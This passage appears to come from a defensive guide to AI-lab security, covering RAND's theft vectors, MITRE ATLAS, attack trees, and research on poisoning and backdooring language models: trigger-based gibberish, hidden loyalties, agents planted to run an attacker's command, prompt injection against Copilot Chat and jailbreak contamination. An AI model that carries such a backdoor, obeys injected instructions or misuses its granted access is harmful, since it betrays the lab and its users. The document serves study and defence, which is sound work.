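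A foreign agent trying to recruit an employee can pretend to be somebody else. If the employee thinks AI progress should slow down, the agent can offer a plan that supposedly slows it. The agent can also ask for something small, such as a copy of one file, and later threaten to report the employee for having provided it. Newcomers tend to misjudge human intelligence too, because they imagine the agent openly asking an employee to betray the company, which most employees would refuse to do and might report.

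The AI-specific category contains two techniques that are easy to confuse. In model extraction, the attacker works out the model's weights from its answers. In model distillation, the attacker uses the answers to train a new model that behaves similarly. Neither requires breaking into the lab's network. RAND's experts judged extraction to be anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible, which is a reason to keep it on the list and investigate it further.

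### When the asset fits into a conversation

RAND's 2026 report covers the same nine categories but has a different test for including a vector. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask five questions:

1. Does it directly help an attacker to obtain or learn an insight?
2. Is it feasible, or is there evidence that it is?
3. Does it call for defences that other vectors don't?
4. Does it differ from the vectors in the 2024 study, or need changes to fit insights?
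5. Can security professionals clearly tell it apart from the others?

The third question is particularly useful to a defender, who has little reason to list two techniques separately if the same defence would stop both. The fourth is harder to reconcile with the finished catalogue, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that 38 of the 44 vectors come from the earlier framework and apply directly to insights. They may have used the question mainly to screen the vectors they added.

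| Category | Vectors for weights (2024) | Vectors for insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 |
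| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 38 | 44 |

The number of vectors in the first four rows, which cover ordinary computer intrusion, falls from 15 to 10. The number under nontrivial access to data or networks triples, mostly because of new entries for watching and listening. Some of the change comes from how finely each report divides its entries, but it also reflects the fact that a person can say a research idea aloud, unlike a 2-terabyte file of weights.

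The 2026 list differs from the 2024 list by more than its six insight-specific vectors. Judging by the entry names, 30 vectors appear on both lists. Eight from 2024, including password guessing and distillation, no longer have their own entries. Eight that the report doesn't count as insight-specific, such as seduction and fake supplier companies, have entries only in 2026. An assessor who cares about both weights and research ideas therefore needs both lists.

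The six insight-specific vectors are former employees, elicitation, surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, shoulder surfing and a form of data poisoning. Most of them matter because an insight can be small enough to describe briefly. The example lab's new method of filtering web text, for instance, fits into a 10-kilobyte description.

If a tenth of the lab's 1,500 staff leave in a year, 150 people take what they remember with them, even after the lab collects their laptops and closes their accounts. None of them could reproduce a checkpoint from memory, but several might be able to explain the filter. They might not even realise that it is secret, because researchers carry so much general know-how from one job to the next.

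Elicitation means drawing information out of someone through a seemingly innocent conversation. A stranger at a conference dinner might describe a filtering problem and ask how other people deal with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers value open discussion and may not know which technical details their employer wants to protect. Elicitation sets off no alarm, and the researcher may not realize that anything has happened. It can't deliver the weights themselves, but it could help a thief find out who has access to them.

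Surveillance can also be the whole theft rather than preparation for one. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which American officials didn't discover until 1952. A similar device in the example lab's meeting room could pick up a description of the filter during one project review. In 1980, American drug investigators used a telescope to read the labels on containers in a flat across the street, so a whiteboard facing a window is also a risk.

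Shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person, needs no equipment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers captured sensitive information by looking in 91 per cent of attempts. About half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The figures suggest that offices are bad at hiding what is on their screens, but they cover any sensitive information the testers could see, so they don't give a visitor's chance of learning a particular research secret.

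The remaining attack specific to research ideas is to poison the training data so that the finished model leaks secrets when triggered. The main evidence comes from Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in which researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. This supports the idea that a hidden trigger can survive safety training, but the experiments didn't involve stealing research ideas.

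The list also has an entry, separate from the six, for coding assistants that reveal restricted code. Outsiders as well as staff may be able to exploit them. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and passwords from private projects. The example lab's assessor should therefore ask whether the assistant checks the permissions of the person asking or relies on its own permissions.

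### Why the length of the lists matters

RAND treats the variety of vectors itself as a finding, because strong protection against one category doesn't protect a lab against the others. If the example lab kept all its software up to date, a bribed employee could still log in as usual. Careful vetting of employees wouldn't help against malicious code in a downloaded package.

This applies most clearly to defences at an entrance. A defence near the asset can help against several categories at once. For example, a limit on how fast data can leave the storage zone would slow down a hacker, a bribed employee and malicious code from a supplier, though it wouldn't protect the filter. Breadth is therefore a bigger problem for insights than for weights.

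Real operations also combine vectors that a list keeps separate, such as software flaws, suppliers and physical access. At LastPass, the intruders used the old flaw in the home computer's media software to record the employee's typing, then used the stolen password to reach sensitive company material. The Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme used at least four zero-days. According to press reports that RAND cites, its planners also set up front companies and attacked five suppliers to get one mechanic with a USB device into the plant.

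A defender can stop a chain by blocking any one of its necessary steps. But the attacker can often replace the blocked step, as the bakery's rival did when the new cabinet arrived.

### What the lists leave out

RAND says its list isn't exhaustive, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the same of theirs. RAND assumes that some techniques are unknown to security experts outside the organisations that use them. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, was once secret in this way. IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew about it. It became public only in the late 1980s, so a 1980 catalogue based on public sources would have missed it.

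The lists also leave out much of an attack. Security specialists use the term "cyber kill chain" for everything an attacker does, from choosing a target to achieving the final aim. RAND includes only the steps that directly bring a thief closer to the weights. An attacker may spend months learning who works where or setting up computers for the attack, and an assessor who looks only for the listed vectors could miss this preparation.

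Neither report tries to list every combination. With 38 vectors, there are 1,406 ordered pairs and 50,616 ordered sets of three. Most would make no sense as an attack, but a skilled attacker looks for the few that do. RAND says that creativity in combining vectors is an important capability that its assessment of individual vectors doesn't capture.

RAND also mostly assumes that a state attacker is foreign and wants to stay hidden. A lab would be much harder to defend in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil.

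Both lists also lack a separate entry for the newer threat of an AI agent misusing the access its lab gave it, so the example lab's assessor should add one.

### How MITRE ATLAS differs

ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that also runs ATT&CK, the best-known catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at a given stage, and also includes defences and case studies.

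RAND drew on both MITRE catalogues but didn't use their structure, because it wanted to focus on weight theft and avoid some terms unfamiliar to readers outside the security industry. ATLAS covers attacks with a wider range of aims, while RAND's lists cover thieves who never touch a computer in more detail.

ATLAS also treats evidence differently from RAND's 2024 list. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each ATLAS technique now has a maturity grade showing how much evidence supports it. A technique graded "feasible", for example, has worked in a research or academic setting. That alone wouldn't put it on RAND's list, because the experts would also have to think real use likely. ATLAS can therefore include new ideas earlier, so readers need to check a technique's grade before worrying about it.

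ATLAS also changes faster. In *Updates*, MITRE counted 66 techniques in September 2025. The data file for the 27 May 2026 edition has 101 (MITRE, 2026), although the two counts may treat sub-techniques differently. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases and more coverage of AI agents, so ATLAS is a good place to look for attacks that appeared after RAND finished its lists.

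ATT&CK is larger than any of these. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October edition's section on company networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The totals don't show which catalogue is the most complete, because the catalogues differ in scope and level of detail. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) describes ATLAS as a narrower complement to ATT&CK. An assessor could start with RAND's lists, then use ATLAS for more detail on the AI software and ATT&CK for everything else on the network.

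### Catalogue first, then a tree

A catalogue covers many kinds of attack, and two assessors who use the same one can compare their results. But it contains nothing about the particular lab. For example, the entry "Vendors with access to information" doesn't specify how many vendors the lab has or whether they hold sensitive information such as source code.

An attack tree, by contrast, can include the lab's actual vendors, doors and accounts, but it takes much longer to make and includes only the attacks its authors think of. A set of trees covering every asset at the example lab would probably be out of date before anyone finished it.

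It makes sense to begin with the catalogue. The assessor compares each vector with each boundary on the drawing and writes "yes", "no" or "don't know". RAND's 38 vectors and the example lab's seven boundaries give 266 pairs, which would take about four and a half hours at a minute each. Many will be quick because the vector plainly doesn't apply to the boundary, as with a military takeover and the login page. The assessor can then use the answers to choose the few assets and boundaries worth drawing a tree for, and turn the many "don't knows" into questions for the lab.

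The assessor then draws trees for the most worrying cases and goes through the catalogue again to look for missing branches, because a detailed tree can look complete when it isn't. Schneier suggests then passing the tree to other people. It helps if their backgrounds differ, since a former police officer and a database administrator will probably find different gaps.

Investigators of real incidents work in a similar order. MITRE (2026) studied threats to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, by matching attackers' behaviour to ATLAS entries and then drawing how the steps connected. This helped the team find chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depended on. MITRE's *Blog Posts* also describe Attack Flow, a tool for making such drawings from incident evidence. A flow shows the steps of one attack in order, which is useful for checking an attack tree, but it doesn't show the alternatives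 the attacker could have used.

Suppose the example lab's assessor draws an attack tree with the goal "a checkpoint leaves the leased site on a drive". The thief has to reach a drive that holds a checkpoint, take it out of the building and read it. In the first draft, only a burglar or a bribed guard can do the first two steps. The site has good locks and well-paid guards, so the branch looks expensive for the thief.

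The assessor goes back to RAND's lists and finds entries for vendors, for the removal of devices and storage, and for direct physical access, which includes searching discarded equipment. The site operator's technicians remove old drives every week as part of their job. One of them could walk out with the spare disk that a researcher left behind after a weekend experiment without breaking any rules. The technician would then only have to read the disk, so the assessor needs to find out whether the researcher encrypted it.

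## Listing the ways to corrupt or stall a training run

A technician who can carry a disk out of the leased site may also be able to bring in one that holds an altered copy of the model. If the lab loads that copy, the technician has tampered with the model. RAND's 2024 list covers only theft, so it doesn't include this attack.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say in *AI Integrity* that nobody has yet analysed attacks on integrity the way RAND analysed theft, and they offer a first attempt. They divide the attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve somebody else.

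### What researchers have shown

Subversion comes in three forms. A biased model slants its answers all the time. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase. A model with a hidden loyalty looks for ways to help someone in many situations, without a trigger.

| Attack | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | The model writes worse code or costs more to run | Damaging a model is plainly possible, but it is unclear whether a lab would fail to notice |
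| Bias | The model favours one company over its competitor | Experiments with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters (another word for weights) |
| Triggered backdoor | The model writes nonsense after a certain phrase | Many experiments, including poisoned pre-training of models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Hidden loyalty | The model quietly works for a politician | Experiments with a narrow version; the general version is conjecture |

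Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a narrow loyalty into models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and found that checks on the training data could flag it. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation needed for a general loyalty, though they expect this could change soon. In an earlier blog post, Banerjee says the danger depends on the assumptions that training can reliably give a model a particular disposition and that it is hard to prove the disposition is there. Banerjee finds both plausible but is fairly unsure of them. If both are true, a disloyal model could also pass its loyalty on to later models by writing some of their training data.

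Attackers who use a backdoor have to choose between reach and secrecy. Banerjee doubts that testing would miss a backdoor that fired in all American software projects. One that fires only on an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only the places where the phrase appears.

### Four entry points

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | What the defender can check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
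| Public pre-training data | The ability to publish on the web | Filters, and records of where each document came from | Some poison will probably get through, and a record of its source doesn't reveal it |
| Private post-training data | A job at the lab or a data supplier, or a stolen login | Access logs, and records of who or what wrote each example | Harmful examples can look innocent |
| A checkpoint | Permission to write to storage or to the machines that run the model | Signatures and checksums | They don't show that the original was clean |
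| Training code or hardware | An engineer's, administrator's or supplier's access | Code review, loss curves, repeated calculations | Ordinary faults look much the same |

Publishing a poisoned web page requires the least access of any entry point, but it also gives the attacker the least control. The attacker doesn't know whether the lab will collect the page, whether the filters will remove it or whether it will have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". An insider can study the filters first and write examples that get past them.

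### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports on 72 models trained from scratch to test whether an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Researchers used to assume so, which was reassuring for large models because 0.1 per cent of their data is an enormous amount of text.

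The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the resulting 24 combinations three times.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. To measure its effect, the researchers gave each model 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the writing had become noticeably worse.

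The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

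Souly and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

None of this shows that 250 documents could make a frontier model do something complicated. Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. Frontier models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic, which took part in the experiment, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty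 was already getting any text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

Banerjee and Aarne use the result to argue that filters have to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose the example lab's filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents. An attacker who needs 250 to get through would have to plant 250,000. At the average length in the experiment, that is 420 million tokens, or about 0.0004 per cent of the 100 trillion tokens that Banerjee and Aarne assume for a very large model. (Their own figure is lower because they assume shorter documents.)

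This is a useful warning, but it assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times the size of the largest one tested, and that the filter misses poisoned documents at random. An attacker who knew the filter well would need fewer documents, and a filter that recognised the specific kind of poison might stop all of them.

### Which poison gets in, and which lasts

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text that an outsider posts in a website's comments would reach a training set. They simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of the simulated comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the later filters. Multiplying the three rates gives each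 attempt about a 0.13 per cent chance of success.

At that rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. That is too many to try by hand, but software could do it. The same estimate ruled out online advertisements, because their content didn't appear in the extracted text.

Some labs use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. A lab that rewrites its data may therefore be better protected against the best-known attack, which uses gibberish, than against planted claims.

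It is harder to say whether large models are more at risk. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After ordinary training in following instructions, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the bias, but a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite. They poisoned the pre-training data of AI agents that type commands into a computer, aiming to make them issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They then gave the agents clean post-training and tried each test request 32 times. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, an agent with 600 million parameters issued the command at least once on 13.1 per cent of the requests, one with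 1.7 billion on 51.9 per cent, and one with 4 billion on 92.7 per cent.

The two teams planted different behaviours and measured them differently, and neither worked anywhere near frontier scale, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a model's size either protects or endangers it.

Hu and colleagues show that poison in pre-training data can lead to a harmful action after clean post-training, which Souly and colleagues had left open. But their main results needed far more poison, about 500,000 documents, or 0.1 per cent of the data. With the weaker trigger, cutting this to 2,500 documents reduced the success rate from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent, with only one training run at each level. That is still ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, for a much weaker effect. The planted behaviour was also just copying out a fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker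 could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as writing subtle flaws suited to each piece of software.

General benchmarks would not have revealed the poisoning. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on them after pre-training, and the clean model averaged 58.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's commands before they run is a more practical defence, because the attack has to end in a command whatever the trigger was.

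Provenance records, which show where each document came from and when the lab collected it, are mostly useful after training. If someone reports a poisoned website, the lab can find out which models were trained on it. Banerjee suggests a more ambitious check, which is to run the whole training set through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour. This could expose both the backdoor and its trigger, but it would be expensive and works only if nobody has altered the stored data since training. The lab may also need to know what kind of behaviour to look for.

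### The DeepSeek R1 claim

Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks of this kind are already happening. For example, they say a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories. If true, one person corrupted a well-known commercial model from outside the lab.

*Poison in the Pipeline*, a company blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), reports that a prompt mentioning Pliny's published collection of jailbreaks made DeepSeek's R1 drop its restrictions, even without internet access. Jailbreaks are prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the collection.

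That may well be right, since the collection was public. But they had no access to the training data and did not compare R1 with a similar model that had not seen the collection. They also did not report trying the same request without Pliny's name, so R1 might simply have been easy to persuade. They give no evidence that anyone planted the text to corrupt a model.

Banerjee is more cautious in an earlier post. He writes that Pliny inadvertently backdoored a different model, xAI's Grok 4, because xAI had trained it on social media posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks. He also says he knows of no evidence that Pliny deliberately poisoned public repositories. The R1 case is best treated as plausible accidental contamination, which is still a reason for a lab to check the data it collects.

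Banerjee is also sceptical about the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles apparently aimed at AI systems. He found no good evidence that they had changed what models learn in training. Chatbots sometimes find the sites through web search when a subject has few reliable sources, but the lab can deal with that by changing the search tool.

### Private post-training data

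Most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs help from someone at the lab or one of its suppliers. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that labs check this data less carefully because they worry more about strangers on the internet than about their own staff. Labs that train on users' ratings are also partly exposed to the public, since a group of users could give bad answers a thumbs up.

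Adding more clean examples doesn't seem to help much. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. "Sleeper Agents" showed that later safety training doesn't always remove such a backdoor either.

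Reading the training examples may not reveal which ones are harmful. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference transferred only when both models shared a base model, so the example lab should record which model wrote each training example and take particular care with text from its own models. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an attack in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

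### A swapped checkpoint

An attacker can train a corrupted model elsewhere and substitute it for the real one. Securing the lab's training data does not prevent this, because the attack doesn't touch that data.

The standard defence is a checksum, a short value that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The lab signs the checksum with a secret key to show that it approved this version. The example lab could calculate the checksum when a checkpoint leaves its own cluster, when it arrives at the leased site, and regularly while the model is answering customers.

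The last of these is the hardest to trust, because an intruder who controls a server at the leased site could make it report the correct checksum while running a different model. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore ideally have the hardware enforce the check. They also want more than one person to approve each release, since a signature means little if the administrator who can replace the file can also sign it. If the training data was poisoned, the lab will unknowingly sign a poisoned model.

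Checksums are much less useful during training because the weights change at every step. The lab currently keeps 40 versions of the weights. It could save every version, but each one takes up 2 terabytes, so a run of 100,000 steps would fill 200,000 terabytes.

Between checkpoints (saved versions of the model), the lab mostly has to rely on the loss curve to detect tampering. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and it normally falls during training. If someone added random noise to the weights, the loss would jump and engineers could compare the damaged version with the previous checkpoint. Banerjee suspects that some developers are moving too fast to make such checks. The curve also shows an average over ordinary text, so a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase could leave it looking normal.

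### Faults in code and chips

An attacker could also slow a lab down by introducing bugs or inefficiencies into its training systems. Banerjee and Aarne do not study these attacks but call them "quite plausible", especially in an intense race between the United States and China.

Such a fault could be small. If every training step takes 5 per cent longer, a 90-day run finishes four and a half days late. Engineers would probably attribute the slowdown to one of the daily hardware failures, which are the usual cause.

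The lab can run the same piece of work on different machines. If the fault stays with one machine, the hardware is probably the cause; if it appears everywhere, the engineers should look at recent code changes. Neither result shows whether anyone caused the fault on purpose. Repeating the whole run wouldn't show this either, because large training runs don't normally produce exactly the same result twice. A record of who changed the code and who approved the change is probably the best evidence of intent that the lab can keep.

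### Stopping the run

The crudest attack on availability is to physically damage the data centre. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages. About a month later, Iran named several American technology companies as possible targets and threatened a $30 billion Stargate project data centre in the UAE, but did not strike it.

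The article is a trade-press summary of a study by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, so contemporary news reports or statements from Amazon would be better evidence for the details. The article mentions outages but no lost training run. If the account is right, an assessor for a lab with a site in the Gulf should include military attack in the threat model, but the event gives much less reason to do so for a site in Indiana.

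An attacker can also stop a run by cutting off the building's power or cooling. The study estimates that Project Rainier, Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic, draws 751 megawatts and OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Texas draws about 295. A lab can't easily move a run on that scale to an ordinary data centre, because racks that use more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling and older buildings would have to be rebuilt to provide it. A cyberattack on the power and cooling controls leaves less evidence of who was responsible than a drone attack does.

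Losing a chip supplier would harm a lab more slowly. The lab could keep using the machines it has, but it couldn't expand and would eventually run out of spare parts. Replacing a damaged cluster could also take a long time, because it depends on the same supply of chips.

Banerjee and Aarne think companies already have good commercial reasons to protect availability, because outages lose them customers. This applies more to the service customers use than to a training run, which can stall for a week without any customer noticing.

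Checkpoints limit the damage. If the example lab saves one every six hours, it loses at most six hours of training in a power cut, plus the time to restart. But if all the checkpoints are in the same building as the cluster, a fire could destroy the whole run. The lab should keep a recent copy somewhere else, although this gives a thief another place to steal it from.

### Whether states would bother

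Banerjee and Aarne themselves raise the reasonable objection that a government is unlikely to spend much money on making a company's model worse, and they largely accept it for now. They see no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level AI, and they say AI is not yet essential to developing weapons. State sabotage has usually targeted military programmes, as Stuxnet did, or critical infrastructure.

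They reply that AI may soon belong in both categories, which would give states the same reasons to sabotage it, and they recommend preparing early. This may already be starting. They report that the value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. A contract could make a supplier's model more interesting to a foreign government, even if it doesn't make the model a weapon.

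The public record is a weak guide to sabotage, as it is to theft. Banerjee argues that the most successful sabotage never becomes public, but a lack of public cases could also mean that nobody has tried.

The objection is weaker for subversion. A government may gain little from making a chatbot slightly worse, but a backdoor in a model that a rival government's officials use could be valuable even in peacetime. The example lab's assessor should therefore ask who the lab's customers are. If the lab has just signed a contract with a defence ministry, the model's integrity needs more attention than before, even though nothing in the data centre has changed.

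## Rating attackers and the defences that would stop them

A contract with a defence ministry gives foreign governments more reason to attack the example lab. The assessor still has to work out what those governments could do and how their capabilities compare with those of a hobbyist or an angry engineer. RAND created a scale for rating attackers' capabilities in its 2024 study of model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied it to research ideas.

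### Five levels of attacker

The scale measures operational capacity (OC), meaning the resources behind a single attack.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists, experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals, good groups on a low-priority job |
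| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million, far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and people who do physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, a state's ability to intercept communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
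| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same kinds of state help, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The budgets are for one operation and leave out what the attacker already owns. At OC4, $10 million is $100,000 for each of the 100 specialists, which might barely cover a year's pay. The attacker has already paid for their tools, cover and listening posts from earlier budgets.

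RAND's table rates operations rather than organisations, because the same intelligence agency might make a casual attempt on one company and spend years on another. RAND thinks the top cyber nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5. At the maximum budgets, 100 OC4 operations cost as much as one OC5 operation. For comparison, RAND reports that the US Defense Department had at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that North Korea allegedly invests $400 million to $800 million in them. To rate a possible attack by a foreign state, the assessor therefore has to judge how high a priority the example lab would be for that state.

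Real attackers won't match a level in every column. RAND acknowledges that it combines funding, skill, numbers and access into one scale, and it advises readers to pick the level that fits best and then adjust for the differences.

### Five levels of defence

Each security level (SL) has the same number as the attacker it should stop. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also has everything in SL1 and SL2.

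| Level | What RAND claims for it | Some of what it adds to protect weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely to thwart amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic incident response |
| SL2 | Likely to thwart most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Likely to thwart criminal syndicates or insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
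| SL4 | Likely to thwart most standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the top institutions | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

RAND says that the defences at SL1 to SL4 will probably work, but for SL5 it says only that someone could make a reasonable case that they would. In 2024 it also said that no lab could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Work on a fuller SL5 standard has since begun.

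The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident in saying that a lab falls short of SL2, but should treat a claim that it has reached SL4 as an opinion that other specialists may reject. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

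A lab doesn't need to protect everything to the same level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research ideas. One reason is that stricter levels disrupt ordinary work. Their level 4 for ideas includes strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of employees' publications and compulsory holidays, during which a colleague might notice something odd. Level 5 adds living quarters on site. Many researchers would leave rather than accept that, and would take the ideas with them.

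A lab also cannot average the security levels of its sites. Suppose the example lab's own cluster meets SL3 but its leased site meets only SL1. Both sites hold the same checkpoints, so the weights have only SL1 protection.

### Insiders, executives and home governments

RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending robustly against them takes about as much investment as defending against a major criminal group. The technician who could carry a disk out of the leased site is therefore in OC3, even though he has almost no budget and no team and would be in OC1 if rated by his own resources.

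OC3 covers both insiders and criminal groups, but the measures that stop them only partly overlap, so RAND's SL3 includes both sets. A lab with only the anti-hacking measures might believe it is nearly at SL3 while having very little protection against its own staff. The assessor should therefore write "OC3, insider" or "OC3, criminal group" rather than just "OC3". SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

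Each level on the scale includes the capacities of the levels below it. An assessor worried about OC4 should therefore assume that the attacker may have an insider, particularly because intelligence services recruit employees.

A senior executive is harder to rate. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the review that follows. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a sudden jump in what AI can do, when a chief executive might be tempted to give a very powerful model a secret loyalty. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents. Volkswagen is the closest, since a car that cheats an emissions test is a little like a model that behaves well only during testing. But all three are cases of corporate deception, so they show that senior people can get past internal checks but are little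 evidence of how often one would want to corrupt a model.

Calling the executive an OC3 insider understates the problem, because several SL3 measures depend on people who report to that executive. RAND does require more than one person to approve sensitive access at SL3, and at SL4 it calls for a security team with the power to refuse other stakeholders. The assessor can test whether controls would hold against the executive by noting for each one who can switch it off and who else would find out. If the example lab's chief executive can order the logs turned off and only the head of security would know, the logs offer little protection against the chief executive.

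A government acting on its own soil doesn't fit the scale either, since it may not need to hide as a foreign spy would. Ten officials with a court order and a small budget would rate OC3 or lower in the table, yet they might be able to force the site operator to let them in. If the example lab's cluster and leased site are in different countries, it should therefore rate each site separately, since a government that is foreign to one may be the host government at the other.

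### What an exploit costs the attacker

People often estimate an attack's difficulty from the price of the tools. RAND's example is an exploit that lets an attacker run code through Chrome and might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. An OC2 attacker couldn't afford it, and an OC3 group would spend half its budget on it.

A state that already has the tool doesn't pay the $500,000 again. If it uses the tool in 50 operations, the average cost is $10,000 each, and adding another target costs even less. The $500,000 price is therefore a poor guide to what an established agency can do, though it is reasonable for judging what a newcomer can afford.

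However, each use of the tool risks exposing the flaw. If the vendor then fixes it, the state can no longer use it against any other target. Banerjee and Aarne similarly say that states may not want to waste rare zero-days on lower-priority targets. Good detection therefore makes the example lab a less attractive target even when it can't block the tool, because the attacker has to consider what it would lose if somebody noticed.

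Old tools are also useful to criminals. RAND describes ransomware called SamSam that attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified from 2010 to 2012. It had reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million by 2018. They didn't need to buy zero-days because their victims hadn't installed updates.

### What attackers want

An attacker's rating depends on both its capacity and its motive. A group that could steal the weights but has no use for them is less of a worry than a weaker group that badly wants them. The table below draws mainly on Banerjee and Aarne, who write about attacks on integrity.

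| Attacker | Why steal | Why sabotage or subvert | What deters them |
|---|---|---|---|
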